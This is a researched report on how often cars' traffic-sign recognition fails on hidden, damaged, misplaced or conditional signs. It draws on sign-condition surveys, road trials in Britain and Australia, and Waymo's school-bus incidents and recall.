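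The Zagreb trial included no placement errors, since the team put every sign where Croatian standards require it and no sign on the track applied to a different road. The European Union (2021) acknowledges in its rules for ISA that systems may encounter misplaced signs as well as missing and damaged ones. To test whether a car can tell which road a sign applies to, a track would need at least a second carriageway or an exit lane, with a sign facing traffic it does not apply to. Drives on public roads include such places. *Connected and Automated Vehicles* describes how Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies, combined road drives with an earlier track trial. Auto Express reports that the British research centre Thatcham drove about 4,500 miles in three newer cars.

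The Zagreb trial also didn't include a tilted or turned sign, although these are easy to arrange on a track. Honda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System Limitations* lists bent, rotated and damaged signs, and signs partly hidden by trees, among the conditions that can impair recognition. It also warns that the display may show a limit higher or lower than the real one. The list gives no angles, so an owner can't tell whether a sign leaning by 10 degrees is a problem.

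## Surveys of how often signs are hidden, tilted or wrongly placed

Honda warns owners about bent, rotated and overgrown signs but does not say how common they are, and a laboratory failure rate matters only in proportion to how often such signs occur. Road authorities and researchers have counted hundreds of thousands of worn signs. They have counted hidden signs much less often, and published figures for turned or misplaced signs are very hard to find.

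### Utah's 97,314 signs

The most detailed count comes from Utah, where a vehicle with a laser scanner and cameras covered more than 6,000 miles of the state's roads at motorway speed in 2012. An operator then looked through the daytime pictures for damaged signs (Khalilikhah and Heaslip, 2017, *Prediction of Traffic Sign Vandalism That Obstructs Critical Messages to Drivers*). An earlier paper on the same survey, *Effects of Climate and Location on Traffic Signs Deterioration* (Khalilikhah, 2013), lists the faults and reports that 6,522 of 97,314 signs (6.7%) were in fair or poor condition.

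| Fault | Signs | Per 1,000 signs |
|---|---|---|
| View obstructed (temporarily in 7 cases) | 134 | 1.4 |
| Stickers or graffiti | 647 | 6.6 |
| Bent | 585 | 6.0 |
| Fallen | 78 | 0.8 |
| Dents, dirt, fading, peeling, rust and other damage | 5,078 | 52.2 |

Obstructed signs were rare, at about one for every 45 miles of road. Leafier places probably have more of them, since fewer than 2% of these signs stood in forest. The table also lists only one fault per sign, so a faded sign behind a tree may be counted only as faded.

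"Bent" could mean that a sign has rotated on its post, is leaning, or has a folded plate. The vehicle recorded which way each sign faced, so researchers could have looked for rotated signs by comparing that direction with the road's, but the published breakdown includes no figure for them.

Khalilikhah and Heaslip classed about 1,500 of the signs (1.5%) as vandalised. Their definition includes dents and gunshots, so this is not the share of signs with something covering the face. In the earlier paper, stickers, graffiti and dents add up to 1,480 signs, and 833 of those are dents, so more than half of the vandalised signs probably had nothing stuck or painted on them.

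The rate of vandalism also varied with a sign's colour and height. Vandals had damaged 3.69% of yellow signs, which were mostly warnings, but only 0.84% of white signs, the colour used for American speed limits. They had damaged 2.46% of signs 5 to 7 feet above the road, compared with 0.12% of those above 10 feet.

### Higher shares under other definitions

One year before the vehicle survey, researchers examined 1,716 signs belonging to the same Utah authority and found that 28% were damaged badly enough to put their legibility in doubt (Boggs, Heaslip and Louisell, 2013, *Analysis of sign damage and failure*). That is four times the share in the vehicle survey, and Utah can't have repaired its signs that quickly. The earlier team used hand-held instruments, and a person standing at a sign probably notices damage that doesn't show in a picture taken from a moving vehicle. The smaller sample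 may also have included more signs in harsh places.

Croatian inspectors also check signs in person, using a hand-held device that measures how much headlamp light the sign face reflects back toward the car. Ferko, Stažnik and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Traffic Sign Quality on the Frequency of Traffic Accidents*, report that 28.88% of 149,435 signs on state roads were not technically correct. About a fifth of the signs fell below the minimum for night reflection. The overall figure is close to Utah's 28% only by coincidence, because many signs that are too dull at night are readable by day.

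*Analiza kvalitete prometnih znakova na državnim cestama u Zadarskoj županiji* (Grcić, 2024), a student thesis on Zadar County in Croatia, counts a sign as correct only if it reflects enough light, follows the current design rules and has no significant physical damage. In the county, 33.15% of signs failed at least one of these tests. (The thesis's conclusion gives this figure as 47.34%, but that is the share of correct signs on the county's worst road.) Since 20.87% of signs failed on reflection, at most 12.28% failed because of damage alone. Design rules dating from 2019 were broken by 17.96% of signs, some of which also failed on reflection. Signs made of the most common material were 9.9 years old on average, so some of the signs that broke the design rules may be older designs.

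None of the three criteria concerns the view of the sign from the road. A new sign behind a hedge could pass them all.

| Place and date | Sample | What counts as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, 2012 | 97,314 signs | Fair or poor condition in pictures | 6.7% |
| Utah, 2011 | 1,716 signs | Damage that puts legibility in doubt | 28% |
| Croatia, 2013–2015 | 149,435 signs | Not technically correct | 28.9% |
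| Zadar County, thesis of 2024 | 11,190 signs | Low reflection, non-compliant design or damage | 33.2% |
| Germany, estimate | National total | Fails technical requirements | 33% |
| France, estimate | National total | Fails legal requirements | 40–50% |

Ferko and colleagues quote the German and French estimates. The French estimate appears to be based on the age of the signs, since the average sign there is 17 years old and has a working life of 8 to 12 years. That makes it weak evidence about what a camera can read.

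### Yearly rates and replacement lists

One widely quoted figure appears in Iowa State University's *How Many Bullet Holes Does It Take to Kill a Sign?* (2019), which reports a belief that one in ten Iowa signs is vandalised each year. Another version of the leaflet, also from the university, states the figure as fact. The figure uses a broad definition of vandalism that includes stolen, flattened and bent signs.

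The share of signs with a fault at any one time is the yearly rate multiplied by how long each fault lasts, in years. If vandals damage 10% of signs a year and crews repair each one after 55 days, about 1.5% are damaged on any given day. Iowa's yearly rate of one in ten and Utah's 1.5% at one time could therefore both be right.

The share of worn-out signs on a replacement list can also be mistaken for their share of all inspected signs. In 2024 the Wyoming Department of Transportation (WYDOT) planned to replace 476 signs in the north-west of the state. WYDOT's *Sign vandalism costs Wyoming taxpayers, compromises highway safety* lists 55 as missing, 53 as vandalised or destroyed, and 368 (77%) as faded, peeling or worn out. Cowboy State Daily's *People Steal Wyoming's Road Signs Because They Think They're "Cool"* (2024) gives the 77% as a share of inspected signs. If inspectors had looked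 at 5,000 signs, for example, the 368 would be about 7% of them.

In Spain, the Asociación Española de la Carretera (2016), a road association, estimated that regional roads needed about 280,000 new signs and that 154,000 signs had reflective sheeting past the manufacturer's recommended date. These figures are useful for a maintenance budget, but the sheeting's date doesn't determine whether a camera can read the sign.

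### Missing and misplaced signs

A survey vehicle can't on its own find missing signs, such as the 55 in Wyoming, because it records only what is there. Somebody has to compare the recordings with a list of where signs should be.

Finding placement errors takes even more information. If a crew leaves a 30 km/h sign behind after roadworks, an inspector will see a clean, upright, reflective sign and mark it as good. To find the error, the inspector would need the authority's record of the limit in force on that stretch. The inspector would also need that record when two signs contradict each other, because pictures alone don't show which one is out of date. Khalilikhah lists signs that private individuals have moved or adjusted as a category of damage but gives no count. None of the surveys above has a figure for turned, misplaced, duplicated or contradictory signs, so nobody can use them to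 estimate how often a car will attribute a sign to the wrong road.

### Laser scans from each lane

A sign can also be hidden from one lane and visible from the next. Zhang and colleagues, who devised the occlusion formula for human drivers, developed a way to measure this. They scanned 4.3 km of road in Xiamen, China, with lasers taking 550,000 measurements a second. Their program uses a 3D model made from these scans and places viewpoints 1.2 m above the road, roughly every 2 m along several lines of travel.

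At each viewpoint, the program computes how visible the sign is and divides the result by the value for an ideally placed sign on a straight, empty road. The sign counts as recognisable if the ratio exceeds 0.71, a threshold the team set by showing 100 pictures to 20 students. The program then finds the longest unbroken stretch over which the sign is recognisable. It compares that stretch with the distance a driver covers, at speeds taken from taxi records, in the 4 or 5 seconds allowed for reading and reacting.

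The published example has four signs, each checked from four lines of travel. A driver needed 40.4 m, which 12 of the 16 combinations of sign and line provided. The other four provided only 29.7 to 38.4 m. These shortfalls all involved the same two signs and occurred on the two left-hand lines, so an inspector driving on the right would have found no problem. On one line, something covered up to 78% of a sign for about 12 m, although the sign was recognisable before and after.

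These limits are meant for human drivers. A car at 50 km/h covers 29.7 m in 2.1 seconds, which is short for a driver but gives a camera about 64 frames at 30 frames a second. A survey for cameras would need a shorter minimum distance and a test of whether the visible part of the sign includes the digits. It would also have to be done in summer, because trees scanned in winter have no leaves.

### Grading signs with vision-language models

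Checking every picture by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to use vision-language models. Zhang, Owor and colleagues (2025) trained three such models to describe a sign's legibility, colour, shape and surroundings in five words each. Software converts the words into scores, and a laser measures night reflection. Their study, *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment*, was submitted for a January 2026 conference.

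The training and test data consisted of 647 pictures of undamaged signs and 706 of damaged ones. Only 89 of the damaged-sign pictures came from the team's own drives around Columbia, Missouri. Another 317 came from a public collection, and the team made the remaining 300 by adding effects such as foliage, poles, stickers and crooked mounting to pictures of undamaged signs. Training on altered pictures is reasonable when real damage is scarce, but the test set came from the same mixture, so good scores may partly reflect the model's ability to spot the artificial effects.

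The two better models scored between 0.67 and 0.76 on how closely their words matched human annotators' words. These scores aren't accuracy rates, because software that compares words often rates opposites such as "clear" and "unclear" as similar.

The team then graded 462 other signs, and the system marked 68 for immediate replacement. The team attributed all 68 to poor night reflection and none to obstruction. The daytime grades don't seem reliable enough to rule out hidden signs. The model described one of the three example stop signs as "partially obstructed" under legibility and "unobstructed" under surroundings. The reflection estimates for all three were negative, which is physically impossible.

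Balanced training data also make it hard to see that most of a model's flags can be false when faults are rare. Suppose a model catches 90% of obstructed signs and wrongly flags 5% of clear ones. At Utah's obstruction rate of 0.14%, it would flag about 51 of every 1,000 signs, and only about one of those would really be obstructed. A survey based on those flags would report an obstruction rate of about 5%.

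A camera survey can instead undercount covered signs, because a detector has to find each sign before a model can grade it. Zhang, Owor and colleagues use a detector in this way. *US Road Sign Detection and Visibility Estimation using Artificial Intelligence Techniques* (AbuKhait, 2024) describes a system that does the same and rates obstructions from an in-vehicle camera. This is circular, since the detector misses the signs that matter most. On the earlier example route, where 50 of 1,000 signs are heavily covered, the detector would find 941 signs, only ten of them covered. The survey would then put the covered share at 1.1% instead of 5%. An independent list of signs, or laser scans from several positions, would reduce this error.

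### Expected failures per 1,000 signs

If s is the share of signs with a fault and f the share of those signs that a car fails to read, the expected number of failures per 1,000 signs is

N = 1,000 × s × f

In Utah, 134 of 97,314 signs were obstructed, so s, the share of faulty signs, is 0.138%. The Zagreb cars failed on nearly every half-covered sign, but a sign behind a branch is often clearly visible from somewhere on the approach, so 50% is a plausible guess for f, the share of faulty signs on which recognition fails. Together these give 0.7 failures per 1,000 signs. Even with f held at 50%, this estimate varies widely with the definition of a faulty sign.

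| Definition of a faulty sign | Share | Failures per 1,000 signs |
|---|---|---|
| Obstructed (Utah, 2012) | 0.14% | 0.7 |
| Obstructed, stickered or painted (Utah, 2012) | 0.80% | 4 |
| Fair or poor condition (Utah, 2012) | 6.7% | 34 |
| Legibility in doubt (Utah, 2011) | 28% | 140 |
| Not technically correct (Croatia) | 28.9% | 144 |

The last figure is about 200 times the first. Sampling error is much smaller than this difference, since chance alone would make the first figure vary only between about 0.6 and 0.8.

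The larger figures are also unrealistic, because cars don't fail on half of all faded or dull signs. A better estimate uses a separate failure rate for each fault. The classifier that Irshad and colleagues tested misread about 10% of naturally weathered signs. If that rate applies to Utah's signs with faults other than obstruction, stickers and graffiti, those faults cause 5.9 failures per 1,000 signs. Stickers and graffiti could add almost none if they sit in harmless places, as most random stickers did in the laboratory, or 6.6 if they always cover the symbol. Adding 0.7 for obstructed signs brings the total to roughly 7 to 13.

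*A Survey of the Inadequacies in Traffic Sign Recognition Systems* puts the share of vandalised signs in Utah at 1.54%. It calls this alarming because in tests, stickers made a system misread stop signs 73 to 100% of the time. Multiplying these numbers would give 11 to 15 failures per 1,000 signs, but that would be a mistake, because the vandalised signs include dented ones and the failure rates are for signs with stickers.

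Signs without any of these faults may account for more recognition failures than all the faulty signs together. The Zagreb cars misread or missed 15% of unaltered speed limit signs. At that rate, cars would fail on about 140 of the 933 fault-free signs in every 1,000. A system that failed on 1% of them would still fail on about nine. However, many of those failures would vary between cars or trips, while an overgrown sign can go unrecognised by every passing car until somebody cuts the hedge.

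The calculation gives every sign equal weight, but drivers pass some signs far more often than others. According to Iowa State University, about 80% of vandalised signs are on roads with little traffic. If those roads had half of all signs but only a tenth of the times a car passes a sign, the share of passes involving a vandalised sign would be about half the share of signs that are vandalised.

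## Measured drives on public roads

Testers can directly measure how often cars show a wrong speed limit by driving production cars on public roads and comparing the dashboard with the limit in force. Counting faulty signs gives only a rough estimate. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, ran such a test with an MG ZS, a BMW i5 and a Tesla Model Y. According to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*, the team drove just over 4,500 miles on a wide variety of roads in more than three weeks.

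Thatcham scored the cars on distance-based accuracy, the share of the distance driven with the right limit on display, and event-based accuracy, the share of limit changes that the car handled correctly. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) gives both scores for the best and worst cars, and Auto Express adds the Tesla's.

| Car | Accuracy by distance | Accuracy by event | Average length of an error, as a share of the distance between limit changes |
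|---|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% | 34% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% | about 12% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% | 17% |

(The last column follows from the other two by the formula below.)

Thatcham ignored delays of up to two seconds, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. At 30 mph a car covers 27 m in that time. A car that reads a sign late but within that limit, perhaps because a parked van hid the sign at first, can still count as correct.

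### Why the two scores differ

Suppose a car drives 100 km and passes 20 speed limit changes. It gets five of them wrong, and each time displays the wrong limit for 500 m. The display is wrong for 2.5 km in total, so the car scores 97.5% by distance. But it got only 15 of the 20 changes right, so it scores 75% by event.

If every stretch with a wrong limit begins at a mishandled change, the two scores are related by

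1 − D = (1 − E) × ℓ / s

where D is distance-based accuracy, E is event-based accuracy, ℓ is the average length of an error and s is the average distance between limit changes. In the example, ℓ is 0.5 km and s is 5 km, so getting 25% of the changes wrong costs only 2.5% of the distance. Applied to Thatcham's scores, the formula suggests that the MG's average error lasted about a third of the way to the next change, twice as long as the BMW's. With a change every 5 km, that would be 1.7 km for the MG and 0.8 km for the BMW.

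Distance-based accuracy gives the first 500 m of a village the same weight as 500 m of open motorway, although a driver arriving from a faster road most needs to know the new limit when entering the village. The MG scored above the 90% by distance that the European approval test requires. Euro NCAP (2024), which publishes safety ratings for cars in Europe, drafted a protocol that awards two points for more than 80% by distance and two for more than 80% by event. On Thatcham's figures, the MG would earn only the two points for distance.

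Event-based accuracy has a weakness too, because it can miss errors caused by misattribution. Suppose the car handles all 20 changes correctly but also reads five signs meant for exit ramps, each of which leaves a wrong limit on the display for 2 km. It would score 100% by event and 90% by distance. Thatcham's method, as Auto Express describes it, checks the display whenever the real limit changes, so it could miss these false changes. If some of the MG's errors were of this kind, its errors at real changes were shorter than the table suggests.

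### What the scores leave open

An event counts as wrong whether the car misidentified the new limit or failed to register it. The published figures also don't separate errors caused by signs behind hedges, turned signs, signs for other roads and mistakes in the map. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham, told Auto Express that the Tesla struggled with LED speed-limit signs and in the countryside, where its map data was poorer, but neither problem involves a hidden, turned or misplaced sign.

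Damaged and hidden signs can hardly explain most of the MG's errors. The car mishandled 25.7% of limit changes, while the large Utah survey found 6.7% of signs in fair or poor condition and only 0.14% obstructed. British signs may be worse, but to explain most of the errors they would have to be several times worse, and the car would have to fail on nearly every faulty one.

The BMW's score supports this. If the cars drove the same routes, signs that no car could read account for at most the 9.7% of changes that the BMW got wrong. The remaining 16 percentage points of the MG's errors would come from differences between the systems. Some of those errors may still involve faulty signs, since a good system might read a half-hidden sign that a poor one misses.

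All three cars also displayed limits of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph, which aren't legal in the UK. The source of these readings is unclear. Car parks and other private sites often have 5 and 10 mph signs, so the cars may have correctly read some signs that applied elsewhere. Al-Ani wants carmakers to filter out values that don't exist in the country where the car is driving. Such a filter would be easy to add, and it could prevent harsh braking when adaptive cruise control follows the displayed limit. However, it wouldn't catch a 30 mph reading from a sign on a side road, because 30 is a legal limit, and rejecting a reading of 100 mph wouldn't give the car the correct limit.

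The size of an error matters as well as its frequency. Al-Ani said the Tesla was usually 10 mph too high or too low when it was wrong, while the BMW was much further off. If the BMW's errors averaged 30 mph, for example, its average error over all limit changes would be 2.9 mph, compared with 1.7 mph for the Tesla, even though the BMW was wrong least often.

### The Australian and New Zealand drives

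Older drives in Australia and New Zealand give more detail about causes. Austroads, the association of road agencies there, tested a range of modern cars on motorways and local roads in Melbourne, Sydney and Auckland. On public roads the cars combined camera readings with stored maps, which made it hard to tell where an error came from, so the team also used a closed track to isolate the raw output of the sign recognition. Austroads' *Traffic signs need changes to support automated vehicles* (2018) lists the main problems as electronic signs, signs that depart from the national standards, and signs on side roads or ramps near motorways. The cars also mistook many advisory signs for legal limits and ignored the conditions written on signs.

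That summary describes types of error but not how often they occurred. The toll-road company Transurban collected more detailed observations on Sydney's 113-kilometre ring of motorways. Its *NSW partially automated vehicle trials* (2018) covers ten cars from nine manufacturers, which drove 7,110 km in total. Observers rode with professional drivers and logged 4,125 observations in an app, and each car had four cameras for checking them. Transurban calls its numbers indicative only and not statistically significant, so the trial is better evidence that an error happens than of how often it does.

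The observers counted a sign only if it required a change from the limit already on the display. When a car showing 80 passes another 80 sign, nobody can tell from the dashboard whether the car recognized it, so a car may have missed a hidden sign without anyone noticing.

Fixed signs were generally easier for the cars to read than electronic ones. In Transurban's later Queensland trial, seven cars misread or failed to read electronic signs 65% of the time on open roads and 95% in a tunnel, according to iMOVE Australia (2020). Those percentages would be a poor estimate for metal signs behind hedges, because electronic signs have a problem that metal signs don't.

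Electronic signs can be hard for cameras to read because their LEDs flicker too fast for people to notice. A camera in a moving car needs a short exposure to avoid blur, so it may capture the sign while some or all of its lights are off. If the LEDs are lit for 2 milliseconds in every 10 and the exposure lasts 1 millisecond, only 30% of frames catch any light from them. Chidambara Raj, Sozio and van der Velden (2020), in *Guidance and Readability Criteria for Traffic Sign Recognition Systems Reading Electronic Signs*, add that different sections of a sign can flicker out of step. A frame may then show only part of a digit, as if the rest were covered. In Transurban's Melbourne trial, a car misread an electronic 80 as 30, although flicker may not have been the reason.

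Testing more cars doesn't always provide more independent evidence. iMOVE Australia notes that the Queensland cars commonly used sign and line detection from one supplier, Mobileye, so they may have shared weaknesses. In Sydney, every car failed to detect certain electronic signs, which suggests a problem with the signs or their position. Only particular cars missed other groups of signs, which suggests a problem with those cars.

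### Signs for exit ramps and parallel roads

Transurban's observers repeatedly saw cars on the motorway display limits from exit ramps, advisory signs just before the ramps, parallel roads and a 40 km/h bus lane in the middle of the motorway. Cars on a ramp or parallel road sometimes displayed the motorway's limit, but this was much rarer. Transurban's *Partially automated driving trial*, about the earlier Melbourne drives, also mentions cars on the main carriageway reading ramp signs.

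These signs were where the road agencies wanted them. A sign that a crew has put in the wrong place is harder still, because its position and direction also point to the wrong road.

Signs on the wedge of ground between a motorway and its exit are especially hard to match to the right road. If the exit leaves at an angle of 5 degrees and a 60 km/h sign stands 3 m from the path of either road, the sign's distance from the car's path doesn't show which road it applies to. Its direction helps little, since signs for the two roads would face only 5 degrees apart. The best angle-measuring model that Chiş and colleagues tested was off by 10 degrees on average.

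Some cars in the Sydney trial could tell ramp signs from signs for the main carriageway, so carmakers were making progress by 2018. The drives don't show whether those cars used the sign's position, its direction, the lane markings or a map.

Most misattributions in the Australian trials would make the displayed limit too low, but two kinds can make it too high.

| Sign | When or to whom it applies | Likely error if another car adopts it |
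|---|---|---|
| Exit-ramp limit | Traffic leaving the motorway | Too low |
| Motorway limit seen from a ramp | Traffic on the motorway | Too high |
| 40 in a bus lane | Vehicles in that lane | Too low |
| 40 on the back of a bus | When the bus's warning lights flash | Too low |
| School-zone limit | At set times | Too low at other times |
| Fixed 100 near an electronic sign | When the electronic sign is blank | Too high if the electronic sign shows less than 100 |

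### Signs on other vehicles and in pictures

Buses in Sydney carry a 40 km/h sign on the back window, with text explaining that the limit applies when the orange lights beside it flash. Transurban's cars often adopted the 40 km/h limit when a bus was driving along the motorway with the orange lights off.

Repeated views can make this error worse. A car doing 100 km/h closes on a bus doing 90 by only 2.8 m a second. If the sign is readable over the last 50 m, it stays in view for 18 seconds, or 540 frames at 30 frames a second. Every frame may show a clear 40, so a majority vote confirms the reading without testing whether that limit applies to the car.

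The same slow approach could reveal the mistake. At 100 km/h, a roadside sign 40 m away doubles in size in less than a second, while the sign on the bus takes seven seconds. A tracker that compares this growth with the car's own speed could recognise that the sign is moving. But the check would fail in a traffic jam, where the bus and its sign may be standing still with the lights off. There, the software has to check whether the lights are flashing or read the text.

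A photograph of a speed-limit sign on a billboard poses a similar problem, except that the limit shown applies to no driver. Transurban doesn't list billboards among the causes it observed. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, part of a current owner's manual, comes closest to an official acknowledgement. It warns that the system may mistake numbers or pictures on street signs or other signs for a speed limit.

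Filtering out advertisements can also lower a detector's score. When Mishra and colleagues added their rule against small advertisements to a rival detector, it relabelled 13.4% of that detector's boxes as unknown objects, which counted as errors in the detection score. The rule would also miss a large, realistic picture of a 60 sign, which a classifier would probably label as a 60 sign and not an advertisement.

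### Limits left over from roadworks

One car in Sydney displayed a reduced speed limit on a stretch where long-term roadworks had ended and no roadworks signs remained. It slowed to that limit without any action by the driver. Transurban concluded that the car seemed to be following an outdated map.

A forgotten sign could produce the same display if the map were correct but the camera read the outdated sign. Giving the camera priority over the map would then cause the error. In the Sydney case, that priority might not have helped, because the camera had no sign to read on that stretch. Although a camera can confirm a new limit by reading a sign, the absence of a sign is weak evidence that an old limit has ended.

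Maps caused other false changes. Some cars displayed a new limit where there was no sign, particularly in tunnels and when leaving underpasses. Satellite positioning is imprecise there, so a car may look up the limit for a different road. On the dashboard this looks like a misread sign, and Transurban's observers often couldn't tell whether a displayed limit came from the camera or the map.

### Limits for certain times and vehicles

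Many signs combine a number with a condition. The engineering consultancy Arup carried out the Austroads study and reported in *Austroads Connected and Autonomous Vehicles Traffic Sign Recognition Trials* that cars driving through school zones read the speed limit but ignored the hours when it applied. The cars also could not read limits for particular types of vehicle.

A school-zone limit that applies three hours a day, five days a week, is in force for 15 of the week's 168 hours. A car that ignores the times and always applies the limit is right for only 9% of the week. Its share of correct trips would be higher, because more people drive when schools open and close. A test at half past eight on a school morning wouldn't reveal the error.

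Conditions on signs can also lead a car to display a limit that is too high. Some electronic signs in Sydney have a fixed sign nearby that gives the limit as 100 km/h when the electronic sign is blank. Transurban's cars sometimes displayed 100 even though the electronic sign showed a different limit. If the operator has lowered the limit to 60 km/h because of a crash ahead, the display could be 40 km/h too high.

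The cars in the Austroads study also couldn't interpret text such as "End Zone" and "Speed Ahead". Missing the end of a zone can leave the old limit on the display, while missing the word "ahead" can make a new one appear too soon. In both cases the car may have read every digit correctly, so the error doesn't depend on how visible the digits are.

### Warnings in owner's manuals

Carmakers still warn about several of these problems. Kia says its system may not work normally if surrounding objects or shadows partly hide a sign, if a sign stands between the main road and an exit, or if the camera detects a sign on a nearby road. Kia also lists signs attached to other vehicles, several signs close together and minimum-speed signs. A manual for another Kia model gives nearly the same list.

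Kia also says performance may suffer when the driver doesn't follow the navigation's guidance, which suggests that the planned route helps to decide which limit applies. If so, a driver who takes an unplanned exit could still see the motorway's limit for a while. Another entry covers sharp or continuous bends, where software can easily match a sign to the wrong road. After the car or its camera starts, the function may not work for 15 seconds, long enough to drive 208 m at 50 km/h.

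A warning in a manual means that the manufacturer considers a failure possible, but it doesn't indicate how often the failure happens. Carmakers may include rare cases to protect themselves from complaints. A missing warning doesn't prove good performance either, so we can't conclude that Kia's system reads bent or rotated signs better than Honda's just because Honda specifically mentions them and Kia doesn't.

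### Drives with research systems

When researchers drive with their own software, they can record what each part of it does, which outsiders can't do with a production car. Some of these drives don't measure accuracy, including the map-making drive by Zhao and colleagues for TS-1M.

Mishra and colleagues drove their system for 55 minutes at night and logged 10,371 recognition decisions. They report processing speed and temperature for that drive, but their accuracy figures come from recorded videos. The system processed 31.63 frames a second in a desk test on recorded video but only 16.18 in the moving car, probably because the computer also had to run the camera, the display and the logging.

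This slowdown could determine whether the system reads a briefly visible sign. In the earlier example of the parked van, the system would have time for nearly four detections at the speed of the desk test, enough to settle on an answer, but only about two in the moving car.

In the recorded videos, darkness and small sign size apparently reduced accuracy more than traffic did. Mishra and colleagues report that vehicles often blocked the view in their dense city video, yet accuracy there was 75.33%, compared with 68.64% in rain and 62.10% on unlit country roads. The city signs were also much larger in the image, with an average area equal to a square of 115 pixels, against 68 pixels in the country. The comparison may understate the effect of traffic, however, because the labels left out signs below a minimum visibility, so a sign completely hidden by a lorry didn't count as a miss.

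A steady display can also be wrong, because locking in the first confident answer can preserve a mistake. When the team removed voting but kept the rule that locks in an answer, the label stayed the same in 98.76% of consecutive frame pairs, but accuracy was only 62.64%. With voting but no locking, the label was slightly less steady and accuracy was higher, at 65.17%.

Martinez-Sanchez, Maquiling and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles*, measured sign recognition on their own drives through roadworks. In about 35 minutes of driving, their system read 21 of 39 fixed speed-limit signs, missed 18 and reported one that wasn't there. It did not misread any speed limits. Recall was 53.85% and precision 95.45%. With so few signs, chance could move recall by about 16 points either way, and the true precision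 could plausibly be as low as 77%.

The researchers attribute the misses to unstable readings in poor visibility, such as rain at night or heavy fog, and don't mention covered or turned signs as a cause. Their strict rule for accepting a sign also contributed. The system had to track a sign for at least 15 frames and read the same speed limit in at least 80% of them. At about 15 frames a second, a sign had to stay in view for about a second. The sign behind the parked van would appear in only five frames, so the system would ignore it even if it read all five correctly.

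Repeated signs made up for some of the misses. In nine of the ten recorded clips, the system read at least one limit by the time the second sign had appeared, so the driver would have received the limit, though perhaps late. Repetition helps only if the road crew puts up a second sign, and it helps less when fog or rain affects both.

The same system detects whether the car is inside an active work zone, using cues such as traffic barriers, construction vehicles and workers. This could in principle help identify forgotten signs, because a temporary 30 limit with no roadworks in sight is suspicious. On 490 recorded sequences, the system found 96.5% of the work zones, but only 68.7% of the zones it reported were real. The false reports could make a sign that no longer applied seem valid. The system's estimate of when the car entered a zone was off by 4.7 seconds on average, or about 115 m at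 55 mph. It was particularly poor at recognising when the car was leaving a zone, which is usually when a temporary limit ends.

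## Incidents, investigations and recalls

Regulators usually examine a failure involving a sign only after a vehicle has done something wrong, so their files are a poor guide to how often such failures happen. But the files can explain a single failure better than a dashboard can, because a regulator may demand the vehicle's video and an account of its decisions. The most detailed files from 2025 and 2026 concern Waymo, the Alphabet company whose taxis have no human driver to overrule a mistake. Its cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras.

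### School buses with the stop sign out

An American school bus has a stop sign on a hinged arm on its left side. The driver swings the sign out and switches on flashing red lights while children get on or off, and other vehicles have to wait.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, opened an investigation the next month. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car approached the right side of the bus from a perpendicular side street. The car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus near children getting off, turned left and drove away along the other side of the bus.

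Waymo told Reuters that the lights and the stop sign were not visible from the car's angle of approach, according to The Autopian's *Waymo robotaxis under investigation for screwing up*. The geometry supports this, because the body of the bus stood between the car and the sign. The sign would also have been edge-on to the car, since an extended stop arm faces the traffic ahead of the bus and behind it. This is the only school-bus case in which the sign was clearly out of view, at least at first.

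But the hidden sign doesn't explain the whole manoeuvre. After the car rounded the front of the bus and turned left, it drove towards the face of the sign at close range. NHTSA's summary doesn't establish whether the software recognised the sign at that point and drove on anyway.

In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars because of what it described as a decision-making error. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, describes a feature that stops the cars from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. After a software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. A car making this mistake must already have recognised the bus and begun to yield, so better detection of the stop sign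 would not have prevented it.

Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to this fault. The first event it knew of happened on the same day as the Atlanta incident, but the report doesn't include the city, and that car slowed to 5 mph, whereas the Atlanta car stopped, by NHTSA's account. The two may be different incidents, so the Atlanta car may have failed because of the hidden sign, the faulty decision or both.

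The August release probably wasn't the only cause. Waymo's engineers found the fault while studying an increase in the rate at which cars passed school buses, which implies that some had passed them before. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools have recorded nine violations since May 2025, three months before the release.

Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025, but violations continued. In Austin, Texas, they continued even after the December recall, according to Education Week. A trade article in the Oregon Legislature's files describes a four-hour test in which a school transport official provided seven buses for two Waymo cars. Another two or three violations followed.

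### An Austin car that asked for help

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, gives a preliminary account of one of the later Austin cases in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car met an oncoming school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

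It was a clear day, and the stop arms were on the side of the bus nearer the car. If the car's path was about 8 m to the side of the signs, its cameras would have viewed them at an angle of more than 60 degrees only within the last 5 m. The NTSB doesn't give the distance at which the car stopped. Three other vehicles drove between the car and the bus while it waited and may have briefly blocked the view, but nothing in the account suggests that the signs stayed hidden.

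The software flagged a possible stopped school bus and gave no answer of its own, as researchers recommend for doubtful signs, but the backup then failed. A safer rule would keep the car waiting until the camera and the assistant both indicated that the signals were off, although this would sometimes hold a car behind a parked bus unnecessarily. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

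In November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether Waymo's 2025 fix was adequate. The review covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to the Bot Mutiny blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

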